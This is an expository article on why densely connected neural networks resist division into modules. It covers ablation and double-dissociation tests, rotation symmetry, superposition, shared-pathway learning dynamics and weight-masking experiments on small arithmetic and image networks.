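# Why densely connected neural networks are hard to split into modules, and the attempts to build modules in

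## What counts as a module in a neural network

A module in an artificial neural network is a part that carries out an identifiable function and depends little on the inner details of the other parts. Modularity is the degree to which a network divides into such parts. Most networks are monolithic, meaning that engineers train them as one piece without dividing them into parts beforehand. Training then often spreads one function over many units and gives each unit many functions, which makes it hard to remove, repair or reuse a part. Researchers disagree about how far this entanglement goes. Studies from 2026 find separable functions in large networks that look thoroughly mixed when examined unit by unit. The disagreement is partly about the evidence and partly about what "module" means.

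### Units, weights and training

The basic element of a neural network is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear activation function. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

a = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where σ is the activation function and a is the unit's activation. One common choice of σ is tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Units sit in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. In a densely connected network every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer, so two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units have a million weights between them. The activations of one layer, taken together, are a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

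Engineers start from random weights and choose a loss L, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, replacing each weight w with w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. Computing all those derivatives was once the bottleneck. Backpropagation removed it by applying the chain rule backwards from the output, which, according to *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), takes an amount of computation proportional to that needed for the prediction itself. In the derivation in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the error signal that reaches each unit is a weighted sum of the errors of the units it feeds, multiplied by the slope of its own activation function. A unit that feeds two functions therefore receives a single number that combines both errors.

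End-to-end training applies this procedure to a whole system at once, from raw input to final output. Engineers may divide the system into parts, such as vision and planning, but the training rule does not use that division. Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, points out that nothing forces a part to learn its intended role, or only that role. He also trained chains of identical 94-weight networks, each of which had to pass one of ten symbols unchanged through a four-unit bottleneck. A single network learned easily, but each additional one multiplied the training effort by roughly ten. With five in the chain, eight out of ten runs had still not succeeded after a billion gradient computations. The chain is an artificial case, and the experiment measures how badly parts can hamper each other's learning, not whether their functions end up mixed. *Putting An End to End-to-End*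 (2019) describes an alternative to end-to-end training, in which gradients stop at the border of each module and every module learns from its own local loss.

### Near-decomposability, and why engineers want it

The social scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic description of nearly independent parts in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He describes a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room are at about the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building. In a matrix of the heat flow rates between cubicles, with cubicles from the same room listed together, the large entries form square blocks along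 the diagonal, and the entries outside the blocks are zero or small.

Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable and gives it two properties. In the short run each part behaves approximately independently of the others. In the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way: once a room has settled, a single thermometer tells its neighbours all they need. (Weak linkage, a connection through a simple signal that does not depend on the parts' inner details, carries much the same thought.)

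Simon's parable of two watchmakers illustrates why modularity matters. Both make watches of 1,000 pieces, and both must put their work down whenever the telephone rings. Tempus's unfinished watch then falls apart, whereas Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten pieces and loses only the one he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each piece added, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon warned against taking that figure seriously as an estimate for biology, but the parable shows how stable parts limit the damage from an accident.

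A densely connected layer starts out with nothing like Simon's blocks, since its weights are random and connect every input to every output. Whether training creates such blocks is an empirical question, but engineers have practical reasons to want them. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) describes modular design as dividing a system into subsystems that people can analyze, debug and recombine independently. The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) gives more specific benefits. It argues that model editing, which means correcting one thing a trained network has learned without harming the rest, cannot succeed unless the task can be divided into disentangled sub-tasks. Modules can also be reused. Researchers have split image classifiers into one yes-or-no module per class and assembled the modules into new classifiers without retraining.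 Separate modules also offer some protection against catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites the weights that an old task needed. Finally, a module with one known sub-task is easier to inspect than a network with no visible divisions.

According to the same survey, modularity has no universally agreed definition. Some authors count a single layer as a module, while others count a whole network. Under a loose enough definition, almost every system is modular.

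### Wiring and function

Much of the confusion about what counts as a module comes from conflating structural and functional modularity. A network is structurally modular if its units form groups with dense connections within them and sparse connections between them. It is functionally modular if different functions depend on different parts of the network, regardless of how the units are connected.

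Researchers usually measure structural modularity with a quantity Q, which compares how strongly a network clusters into groups with what random wiring would produce. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, studied two groups of 25 units, with full connections inside each group and a fraction p of the possible connections between them. Here Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), which is 0 when the groups are fully joined and 0.5 when nothing connects them. Each group received its own handwritten digit, and the task required the groups to exchange, ideally, a single bit. Even above Q = 0.4, where at most about one in nine of the possible cross-connections remains, the groups specialized only weakly; specialization rose sharply only near the maximum Q. Although this is a toy network, it is enough to show that modular wiring does not guarantee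 modular function. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) suggests a possible explanation, which is that signals travel along chains of several connections, so separating the groups would require limiting these longer walks between them as well as the direct links.

Functional modularity is harder to define. Béna and Goodman take four criteria for a functional module from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and later refinements of his account. The module carries out part of a larger function, responds only to certain kinds of input, has limited access to information outside itself, and can be damaged without disrupting other modules. Lange and colleagues take a more mathematical proposal from Hod Lipson, in which a part of a system is less modular the more its elements' effect on the system's performance depends on elements outside the part.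 For two units with activations hᵢ and hⱼ, the second derivative of the loss L, ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ, measures this dependence. When it is near zero, a small change in one unit barely changes the effect on the loss of a small change in the other.

A unit's "function" can mean how it responds to inputs or how it affects outputs. Lange and colleagues grouped the hidden units of small digit classifiers both ways, and the two groupings agreed very little. So units that respond to the same kind of input don't necessarily affect the same kind of output. The effect on outputs is what matters for removing or repairing a function.

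### Specialization and reuse

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) uses the example of a network that must compute both a × b and (c + d) × e to distinguish two properties one might want from modules. Specialization means addition and multiplication run on different parts of the network, and reuse means both multiplications run on the same part. A network with one adder and two separate copies of a multiplier has specialization without reuse. If addition and multiplication share weights, so that adjusting one disturbs the other, the functions are entangled.

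Specialization and reuse also have different benefits. Specialization lets an engineer retrain the adder without changing multiplication. Reuse reduces the data needed, because a shared multiplier learns from the examples of both expressions. It can also widen the range of what the network does correctly. If a, b, c and d are all between 0 and 9, c + d can be as large as 18, so a shared multiplier trains on larger numbers than a × b alone would provide. This is relevant to compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements. Csordás and colleagues treat both properties as matters of degree, but they do not call a network modular if it lacks specialization.

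They also look for functions in weights rather than units. The output units that display the answer have to serve both addition and multiplication, and they do little more than carry signals. The weights leading into them do the computing, and two functions may share a unit while using different weights.

### Ablation and double dissociation

A part of a network can be active during addition even if addition doesn't need it. Ablation tests for a causal role by removing or overwriting the part and measuring which functions suffer. Psychologists have done this to trained networks since the late 1980s to imitate brain injury. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) lists the usual methods, which include cutting connections, deleting units (the same as cutting all their outgoing connections), adding noise to weights or activations, and shrinking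 all weights by a common factor.

Csordás and colleagues look for modules at a finer scale, among individual weights. They freeze a trained network and learn a mask, which marks each weight as kept or removed, to find the weights that addition needs. Then they invert the mask, removing those weights and keeping the rest. If the removed weights serve only addition, the network should fail at addition but still multiply. The inversion gives a clear answer only when the two functions share no weights.

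One such result is weak evidence. If damage to some part ruins multiplication but spares addition, multiplication may just be more fragile. In the networks of Csordás and colleagues, it used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so random damage is more likely to affect it. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to part A harms only function A and damage to part B harms only function B. A difference in fragility cannot explain both effects. In the standard human example, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* also uses, injury to Broca's area impairs speaking and injury to Wernicke's area impairs language comprehension.

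Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, quantify the test with the double dissociation index. For each of the two ablations, they record the drop in accuracy on the targeted function and on the other function. The index is the smaller of the two targeted drops minus the larger of the two drops on the other function, or zero if the difference is negative. If removing the adder lowers accuracy by 40 points on addition and 5 on multiplication, and removing the multiplier lowers it by 50 points on multiplication and 10 on addition, the index is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. It approaches 1 only when each ablation eliminates the targeted function and leaves the other intact.

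Some critics question whether a double dissociation is evidence of modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites older work in which double dissociations appeared in distributed networks without strongly separable components. The kind of damage can matter too. In a model of how people name objects, Guest and colleagues found that cutting connections harmed the naming of artefacts more than that of animals after training on one set of examples, but harmed naming in general after training on another. They attribute the difference to the statistics of the examples. These objections are weaker when a researcher can remove exactly the part in question, many times over, and check the result on fresh data. Still, a double dissociation establishes only that two functions depend on different parts, not that either part could work alone.

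### Three strengths of functional modularity

So far a "part" has meant a set of units or weights. Saha and colleagues also allow it to be a subspace, a set of directions in the space of a layer's activations, which need not line up with single units. If the vector h holds the activations of a layer of D units, a D × D matrix Q re-describes them as z = Qh. The entries of z are divided into a block for function A, a block for function B, and a remainder for everything else the layer carries. Ablating A means computing z, setting the A block to zero, mapping back with the inverse of Q, and running the rest of the network. Functional modularity has three strengths, depending on which matrices are allowed as Q.

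Unit-level modularity allows only reordering the units, so the two functions must already occupy separate units. Orthogonal modularity allows any rotation of the space, which preserves lengths and angles. Linear modularity allows any invertible matrix whose condition number, the ratio of its greatest to its least stretching, is below a fixed bound. Every reordering is orthogonal and every orthogonal matrix is invertible, so a network that meets a stricter definition also meets the looser ones.

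A layer of two units is enough to show how a network can fail at the level of units and pass after a rotation. Let s be a sum and p a product that later layers need, and let the units carry

h₁ = (s − p)/√2 and h₂ = (s + p)/√2.

Later layers recover the sum s as (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and the product p as (h₂ − h₁)/√2. Deleting the first unit makes both formulas return (s + p)/2, which ruins both functions. Deleting the second unit also ruins both, so the layer looks completely entangled when tested one unit at a time. But rotating (h₁, h₂) by 45 degrees gives (s, p), and the two functions doubly dissociate in these rotated coordinates. Setting the first coordinate to zero and rotating back removes the sum and leaves the product exact, and setting the second to zero does the reverse.

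Rotation is not always enough to separate the sum from the product. Suppose the units instead carry h₁ = s + p and h₂ = p, so that later layers compute the sum as h₁ − h₂ and read the product directly from h₂. Deleting h₁ harms only the sum, but deleting h₂ harms both, which is a single dissociation. No rotation can separate the two, because the directions from which later layers read s and p are not orthogonal. The invertible map that sends (h₁, h₂) to (h₁ − h₂, h₂) separates them completely, and its condition number is low, at about 2.6.

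Trained networks can behave like the rotated example. Saha and colleagues report recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step, whose index was zero when measured on units and 0.37 after a rotation. The index measures whether one computation survives the loss of another. It does not measure superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions.

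A successful separation is weaker evidence of modularity when the permitted map is more flexible. A general matrix for a layer of 256 units has 65,536 adjustable entries, so it could create a separation that the network itself lacks. This is why the condition number is bounded and ablation with held-out data is required. The levels also differ in what they allow an engineer to do. With unit-level modularity, later parts need connections only to the units that serve them, and an engineer can delete a function along with its wiring. With subspace-level modularity, an engineer can use a known matrix to switch a function off or alter it, but every unit may still have to stay in place because each one also carries part of something else.

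## Why gradient descent mixes functions in the same units

The layer that carried (s − p)/√2 and (s + p)/√2 preserved both the sum and the product, but neither was aligned with a single unit. Training can produce such a layer in several ways, four of which have a worked-out theory. First, rotating a hidden layer often leaves the loss unchanged. Second, weights that serve many tasks learn faster than weights that serve one. Third, a layer may have fewer dimensions than the network has things to represent. Fourth, the training data can favor a mixed code over a separated one. Each of these has been shown in small models, but how much they matter in large networks is unknown. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that nobody has measured how much rotation, training noise and lack of capacity each contribute to mixed units in a trained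 model.

### Rotations that leave the output unchanged

A network with one hidden layer and no activation function has output y = W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ multiplies the hidden activations by Q but leaves the output unchanged, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x. The loss is therefore the same on every input.

Suppose the task is to compute y = (2a, 3b) from the inputs a and b. In the obvious solution the first hidden unit carries a, the second carries b, and each is a module. Rotating this layer by 45 degrees gives

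h₁ = (a − b)/√2 and h₂ = (a + b)/√2,

and the output weights turn with it, so that y₁ = √2(h₁ + h₂) and y₂ = (3/√2)(h₂ − h₁). For a = 1 and b = 3 both versions return (2, 9). Only ablation reveals the difference:

| Hidden layer | Intact | First unit removed | Second unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | (2, 9) | (0, 9) | (2, 0) |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (2, 9) | (4, 6) | (−2, 3) |

As with the sum and the product, removing either rotated unit ruins both outputs.

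Gradient descent does not undo the rotation. If two training runs use the same data, and the second starts from the first run's initial weights with the hidden layer rotated, then the second run's gradients are rotated copies of the first's. Its weights therefore remain a rotated copy after every step. If the starting weights come from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction, all rotations of the final solution are equally likely, and the solution that separates the functions is only one of a continuum. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) shows the same freedom in exact solutions for the training dynamics of a family of linear networks. The data determine the relevant directions at the input and output, but each hidden layer keeps an arbitrary orthogonal matrix.

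Word embeddings, the vectors language models use to represent words, are a practical example. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that applying a random invertible matrix to the embeddings, and its inverse to the weights that follow, would not change the model's outputs. So there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of an embedding to mean anything.

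An activation function restricts this freedom because it acts on each unit separately. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns max(0, z), so it keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In the rotated layer above, a ReLU would turn h₁ = −√2 into 0, and the network would return (4, 6), the same wrong answer as after ablation. The separated layer, with a and b positive, would still work. For ReLU layers, the only changes that are always harmless are reordering the units and multiplying a unit by a positive factor that the next layer divides out.

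Even with a ReLU, hidden units can sometimes be rotated without changing the network's output. If the inputs stay within known limits, a bias can keep the rotated units above zero for every input, so the ReLU never cuts anything off, and the output layer can subtract the bias again. Elhage and colleagues accordingly treat an activation function as a minimum condition for units to have meanings of their own, and they often find features that don't line up with units even when the network has one.

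Weight penalties also differ in whether they change under rotation. An L2 penalty, or weight decay, adds the squares of all the weights to the loss. Rotation preserves this sum, which is 15 in the example both before and after. An L2 penalty does limit stretching, because it is lowest, at 10, when the two layers divide the factors 2 and 3 evenly between them. But every rotation of that solution also has a penalty of 10. An L1 penalty adds up absolute values instead, and the rotation raises it from 7 to about 9.9. It therefore favours the separated network, which is why researchers have used L1 penalties to encourage modules. It works in this example because each output needs only one input. If a and b were each spread across many inputs, as an object's position is spread across pixels, the sparsest weights might not be the ones that separate them.

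One might hope that the data would single out the right axes without any labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible in general. They assume that a few independent factors z, such as an object's position and colour, generate the observations x. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes one coordinate. Their theorem states that for two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f with two properties:

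- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor, almost everywhere.

The factors f(z) could therefore have produced the same distribution of observations as z. A method that has only the observations cannot determine which set of factors is the true one, and a representation that is disentangled for z is entangled for f(z). If the factors are Gaussian, f can be a rotation. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as the uniform distribution on a square.

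This proves that unsupervised disentanglement needs assumptions about both the model and the data. It doesn't prove that every such assumption fails, and it doesn't apply to networks that train on labels. The accompanying experiments were still discouraging. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven image data sets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

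Training on labels can separate variables into different subspaces, even when single units stay mixed. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025) consider a network that receives noisy, scrambled measurements of D variables and must answer many yes-or-no questions, each about which side of a flat boundary the variables lie on. They prove that if the boundaries face in at least D independent directions, a network that answers optimally must contain an estimate of all D variables. If the output function is sigmoid-like, a linear map can read out the estimate. When there are many more random questions than variables, the variables also occupy orthogonal directions. Experiments on recurrent networks with two variables agreed with the theory. A linear readout fitted on three quadrants of the variables' range explained a median 96% of the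 variance in the fourth, although single units still mixed the variables. Separating variables is weaker than separating functions, but it has the form of orthogonal modularity without unit-level modularity.

Output labels alone do not distinguish one rotation of the hidden layer from another, so modules can appear in single units only if something else in the architecture or objective does.

### Weights that serve many tasks learn fastest

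Rotation symmetry makes mixed layers as likely as separated ones, but differences in learning speed can favour sharing. Saxe and colleagues derived this learning-speed effect for gated deep linear networks. Instead of ordinary activation functions, these networks use gates, set in advance by the designer, that switch units and connections on or off for each example. Each route through the network is linear and can be analysed exactly, while the whole network can compute nonlinear functions. On XOR, a small task that no linear network can solve, the learning curve of a gated network with four routes closely matched that of an ordinary ReLU network.

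Their main example is a set of routing tasks. The network has M groups of inputs and M groups of outputs, and in each task it reads from one input group and writes to one output group, so there are M² tasks. The mapping from input to output is the same in every task. A layer of hidden weights lies between the input weights and the output weights, and the designer can choose the number of tasks, P, that share a pathway through it. P is 1 if every task has its own pathway and M² if all tasks share one.

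The gradient for a set of weights is a sum over all the active paths that run through them, so weights on more paths receive more gradient. To turn this into equations, Saxe and colleagues split the mapping into independent components. For one component, let u be its strength in the input weights and in the output weights, and v its strength in the hidden weights. If training covers all M² tasks, then

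τ du/dt = (√P/M²) · v u (s − v u² d)

τ dv/dt = (P/M²) · u² (s − v u² d).

Here s measures how strongly the component links inputs to targets, d is its variance in the inputs, and τ sets the time scale. The product v u² is the effect of the whole pathway on the component, so the bracket is the remaining error. Learning stops when v u² reaches s/d, which is the same end point for every P, and only the factors in front differ. For M = 10, both factors are 1/100 when each task has a separate pathway. When all tasks share one pathway, the factors are 1/10 for the outer weights and 1 for the hidden weights.

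When a network has both shared and separate pathways, their contributions add up to one output, so whichever pathway grows first removes the error the others would have learned from. Saxe and colleagues describe this as a race that the most widely shared pathway wins.

This account predicts that sharing depends on how many combinations of input and output group the network is trained on. In simulations with M = 10, shared pathways reliably dominated once training covered about 40% of the combinations, and the network then also performed the tasks it had not been trained on. Saxe and colleagues found roughly the same threshold with real images, using 10,000 tasks built from handwritten digits and 1,600 from small photographs by rotating the inputs and permuting the outputs. The account also predicts that sharing requires small starting weights. Networks with large starting weights fitted the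 training tasks equally well, but they kept their random initial features, which differed between input groups, and failed on the other tasks.

The theory explains why training builds common parts better than it explains the other side of entanglement, why training fails to build separate ones. In the routing task, sharing amounts to reuse, since every task needs the same mapping. The shared pathway would still get in the way of an engineer who wanted to change one task alone, because the hidden weights serve all M² tasks. But the theory doesn't show that functions with nothing in common end up in the same weights.

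The speed advantage also depends on the arrangement. The tasks of Saxe and colleagues run in parallel, while Glasmachers connected identical networks one behind the other in a chain. When he repeated his experiment with all the networks in a chain sharing their weights, so that they received gradients from every position at once, the training effort grew about as steeply as before and was even higher.

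Gradient descent would stop favouring shared weights if the tasks required different mappings, if training covered only a few of the combinations, or if gates opened a different pathway for each function from the start.

### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. A rotated layer still has at least as many dimensions as features. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which mixes them more thoroughly than rotation does.

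The toy model of Elhage and colleagues has n features x₁ to xₙ. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses them into a hidden vector h = Wx with only m dimensions, and the transpose of W, a bias and a ReLU try to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Training minimizes

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The i-th column of W is that feature's direction in the hidden space. If two directions overlap, then reading out one feature also picks up part of the other, which is called interference.

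Without the ReLU, interference from storing extra features always increases the loss more than representing those features reduces it, so the trained model gives the m most important features perpendicular directions and drops the others. The same happens with the ReLU when features are dense, but as the sparsity S rises, the model starts to store additional features in overlapping directions, beginning with the less important ones.

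An example with two features and one dimension shows why. Let W = [1, −1], so that h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) recovers x₁ exactly if only x₁ is present, and ReLU(−h) recovers x₂ exactly if only x₂ is present. The code fails only when both are present. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected error for features that are 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Storing one feature and dropping the other gives an error of p, while storing both in opposite directions gives 2p², which is smaller whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, the errors are 0.05 and 0.005. The nonlinear readout is essential because a linear one explains at most half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

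The same logic holds for larger models. When features are very sparse, most inputs that contain any feature contain just one. For those inputs, the ReLU removes all negative interference, so that interference adds no error. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference. Each feature gets its own dimension, shares one, or gets none, and the transitions between these outcomes are abrupt.

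A rotation cannot undo superposition, because when there are more features than dimensions, some feature directions must overlap and no invertible matrix can give every feature its own coordinate. In the example above, deleting the only dimension removes both features. But a function usually involves many features, and two functions could in principle keep their features in separate subspaces. In the trained toy models, features similarly form small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. Features overlap within a group but are at right angles to those in other groups.

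The groups depend on the statistics of the features, though, and nothing in the toy model ties them to functions. Overlap causes the least error between features that rarely occur together. This may well describe features that belong to two unrelated functions. If so, superposition would tend to overlap the features that an engineer wants to keep apart.

Storing features is also easier than computing with them. Shi and colleagues trace a dispute over whether trained networks share units for computation too. In the first experiment, a network with 50 hidden ReLU units had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs, and it reached a lower loss than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest. Later work showed that the target also contained a linear mixture of the inputs, and that the advantage disappeared without it. When the mixture was removed, training with squared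 error produced a network that handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. Training with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones, did produce shared units. Each input then used five to seven of the 50 units, and each unit handled ten to twelve inputs. Scarce width therefore did not make this network share its units until the loss also heavily penalized dropping a function.

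Mixing may be useful if superposition lets a network represent more. Recent work on scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as the model grows, supports this. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) varied the amount of superposition in a version of the toy model by changing the weight decay. Strong decay suppressed superposition, while a reversed decay that pushed the feature directions towards length 1 produced a lot of it.

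With little superposition, the loss came from the features that the model dropped, so how fast it fell with width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, every feature had a direction and the loss came from overlaps between directions. When many directions share a model of width m, their squared overlaps are typically about 1/m, and the loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. At equal width, models with more superposition had a lower loss. Liu and colleagues also examined four families of open language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). They suggest that encouraging superposition could let smaller models match larger ones.

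The weak point in the argument is the step from the toy model to language models. Liu and colleagues treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as one feature, and they measure overlaps only in the final weights that turn activations into predictions. As Shi and colleagues observe, this leaves out the intermediate layers, where most functions would have to separate. A matching exponent does not prove the mechanism either, since other sources of loss might shrink at a similar rate.

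In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, a follow-up on training time, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to imitate a fixed one, with or without a narrow layer that forces 1,024 features into superposition. Without superposition, the network learned the features one after another, the frequent ones first, and in one setting the loss fell only as t^−0.09, where t is training time. With superposition, it learned them in parallel, and the exponent was close to −1 in every setting. Halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as many steps at the first rate and twice as many at the second. However, both rates apply only to the middle of training, and the narrow layer limits how low the loss can go. Superposition may also not explain the whole difference, because only the network with superposition had a ReLU and a bias, and Chen and colleagues state that the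 exponent near −1 appears only with both.

The toy model would need a layer at least as wide as the number of features to give each feature its own dimension, and even that width doesn't guarantee it. Shi and colleagues describe small models with enough units for every feature, in which random starting weights placed several features on the same unit and a sparsity penalty or noise kept them there. If the layer remains narrower than the number of features, the realistic aim is to confine the overlap to features that serve the same function.

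### Combinations missing from the data

Even with enough width and a preferred set of axes, separate units may not be the best code. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) derive an exact condition for when they are. They consider networks that perfectly reproduce a set of variables through a linear hidden layer whose activations, like the firing rates of neurons or the outputs of ReLUs, cannot be negative. Among such networks, they look for the one with the lowest energy, defined as the average sum of squared activations plus a penalty on squared weights.

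Since activations cannot be negative, each unit needs a bias that raises its lowest value to zero, and this bias uses energy on every input. Whether mixing two variables uses less energy than separating them depends on the size of the bias. For variables a and b, we can compare a pair of units that each encode one variable with the same pair after a 45-degree rotation, giving each unit the smallest bias it needs. The rotation does not change the weight penalty, so only the activations affect the comparison.

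Suppose the data are the four corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), all equally common. The separated units carry a + 1 and b + 1, and the pair has an average energy of 4. A rotated unit carries (a + b)/√2, which falls to −√2 when both variables are at their lowest, so it needs a bias of √2. This gives the rotated pair an energy of 6, more than the separated pair. Now suppose the data are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The variables never reach their lowest values together, so a bias of 1/√2 is enough for each rotated unit. The rotated pair then has an energy of 2, less than the separated pair's 3, so the mixed code is more efficient.

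Which code is better depends on which combinations of extreme values of a and b occur at all, not on whether a and b are statistically independent. In the first data set they are independent, but if (1, 1) and (−1, −1) became far more common than the other two corners, a and b would be strongly correlated and the energies would still be 4 and 6. In the second data set a and b are uncorrelated, yet mixing is better.

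In the general theorem, the lowest value of each variable and the correlations between the variables define an ellipse around the mean of the data. The optimal code is separated exactly when the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every data point, encloses this ellipse. In both examples the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The square encloses it, but the diamond formed by the second data set cuts through it. The code therefore always separates if the data include every combination of extreme values. The strength of the weight penalty does not affect whether the code separates.

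Dorrell and colleagues checked the theorem on a data set where removing a single point changed the optimal code from separated to mixed. They then tested whether the trend holds in nonlinear networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. One network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to report the pixel's region and its place within that region. With penalties on activations and weights, the network used separate units for the two answers when the data included every combination of them. Removing combinations from the corners of the range made units mix the answers, but removing those along the diagonal did not. Correlations that left the corners in place caused less mixing than removing the corners. An image autoencoder and several recurrent networks showed the same pattern.

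Without the energy penalties, the pixel network failed to separate the two answers even when they were independent. In the linear theory, separation comes from penalizing activity while forbidding negative activations, and ordinary training rarely includes such a penalty. Weight decay alone does not break the tie between rotations in the first example. The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, which is why a single rare data point can change whether the functions separate. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed small errors, the network ignored points of very low probability.

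Under this theory, getting modules requires changing the training to penalize activity and the data to include the extreme combinations of the variables. Including those combinations is a weaker requirement than making the variables independent. In a simulated navigation task, Dorrell and colleagues trained networks to track both their own position and their displacement from a reward. The rewards were placed at random in some rooms and at one of two fixed places in the others. As the share of rooms with fixed rewards rose, the networks continued to encode position and displacement in separate units, and mixed them only when every room had fixed rewards.

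## Small networks whose ideal parts are known

A network that has to compute both a + b and c + d needs only one adder. For a task like this, researchers can write down the best decomposition in advance and check whether training finds it. They have done this with small networks for arithmetic, simple commands and images, and their results do not all agree.

### Finding the weights a function needs

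To learn their weight masks, Csordás and colleagues give each weight wᵢ of the frozen network an adjustable number lᵢ, which sets the probability pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)) of keeping that weight. All the probabilities start at 0.9. At every step the method draws a 0 or a 1 for each weight with these probabilities, multiplies the weights by the draws, and runs the resulting network on examples of one function, such as addition. Gradient descent then changes only the lᵢ, so as to lower

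L + α Σᵢ lᵢ,

where L is the loss on that function and α sets how strongly the second term pushes unneeded weights towards removal. A random draw has no useful derivative, so the gradient comes from a smooth approximation. At the end, the mask keeps the weights whose probability is above one half. To choose α, Csordás and colleagues raise it until a mask for the whole task begins to lose accuracy, and then lower it slightly.

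The mask is binary because intermediate values could rescale the weights and so build a function that the network never had. Even a binary mask might build a new function through the choice of which weights to keep. To check this, Csordás and colleagues applied finished masks to only about half of a network's weights, in either the early layers or the late ones. If masking had changed the computation, the masked half should no longer have worked with the unmasked half. Accuracy fell only a little in almost every case. The exception was a very large feedforward network with masks on its early layers, but a smaller version of it behaved like the rest.

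Csordás and colleagues first tested specialization. A network receives two two-digit numbers and a signal to add or multiply them, and returns the last two digits of the result. Both operations use the same input and output units, which encourages sharing. They tried a feedforward network with layers of 2,000 units and an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores. The masks for the two operations overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in the hidden layers, so the networks separated the operations to some degree.

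The separation was too weak for a double dissociation. Removing the addition weights from the feedforward network cut its accuracy to 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication. Removing the multiplication weights cut accuracy to 17% on multiplication, but also to 20% on addition. For these averages, the double dissociation index is 0.83 − 0.80 = 0.03. In the LSTM, either removal cut accuracy on both operations to 6% or less, and the index is zero. Removing the multiplication weights may have hurt addition partly because there are so many more of them.

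Image classifiers gave a clearer result. In a 110-layer network that sorts photographs into ten classes, removing the weights needed for only one class lowered accuracy on that class by as much as nearly 100% and had little effect on the other classes.

### Two adders where one would do

The double-addition task tests reuse. The network computes a + b and c + d, again keeping the last two digits, with separate input and output units for each sum. A feedforward network cannot run one adder on two pairs at once, so it received one pair at a time, with the other inputs at zero. One LSTM received both pairs together for six time steps and could have added them in turn. Another received one pair after the other. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent; guessing would score about 1.

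| Network | Sum tested | Only a + b weights kept | a + b weights removed | Only c + d weights kept | c + d weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | a + b | 100 | 20 | 1 | 92 |
| Feedforward | c + d | 1 | 94 | 100 | 21 |
| LSTM, both pairs together | a + b | 100 | 2 | 1 | 99 |
| LSTM, both pairs together | c + d | 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | a + b | 100 | 4 | 1 | 99 |
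| LSTM, one pair at a time | c + d | 1 | 96 | 100 | 3 |

Removing one adder barely harms the other. The double dissociation index is 0.71 for the feedforward network and 0.92 for the LSTM that received one pair at a time. These networks are highly modular by that measure, yet both modules do the same job. A high index is therefore desirable only if the two functions ought to be separate.

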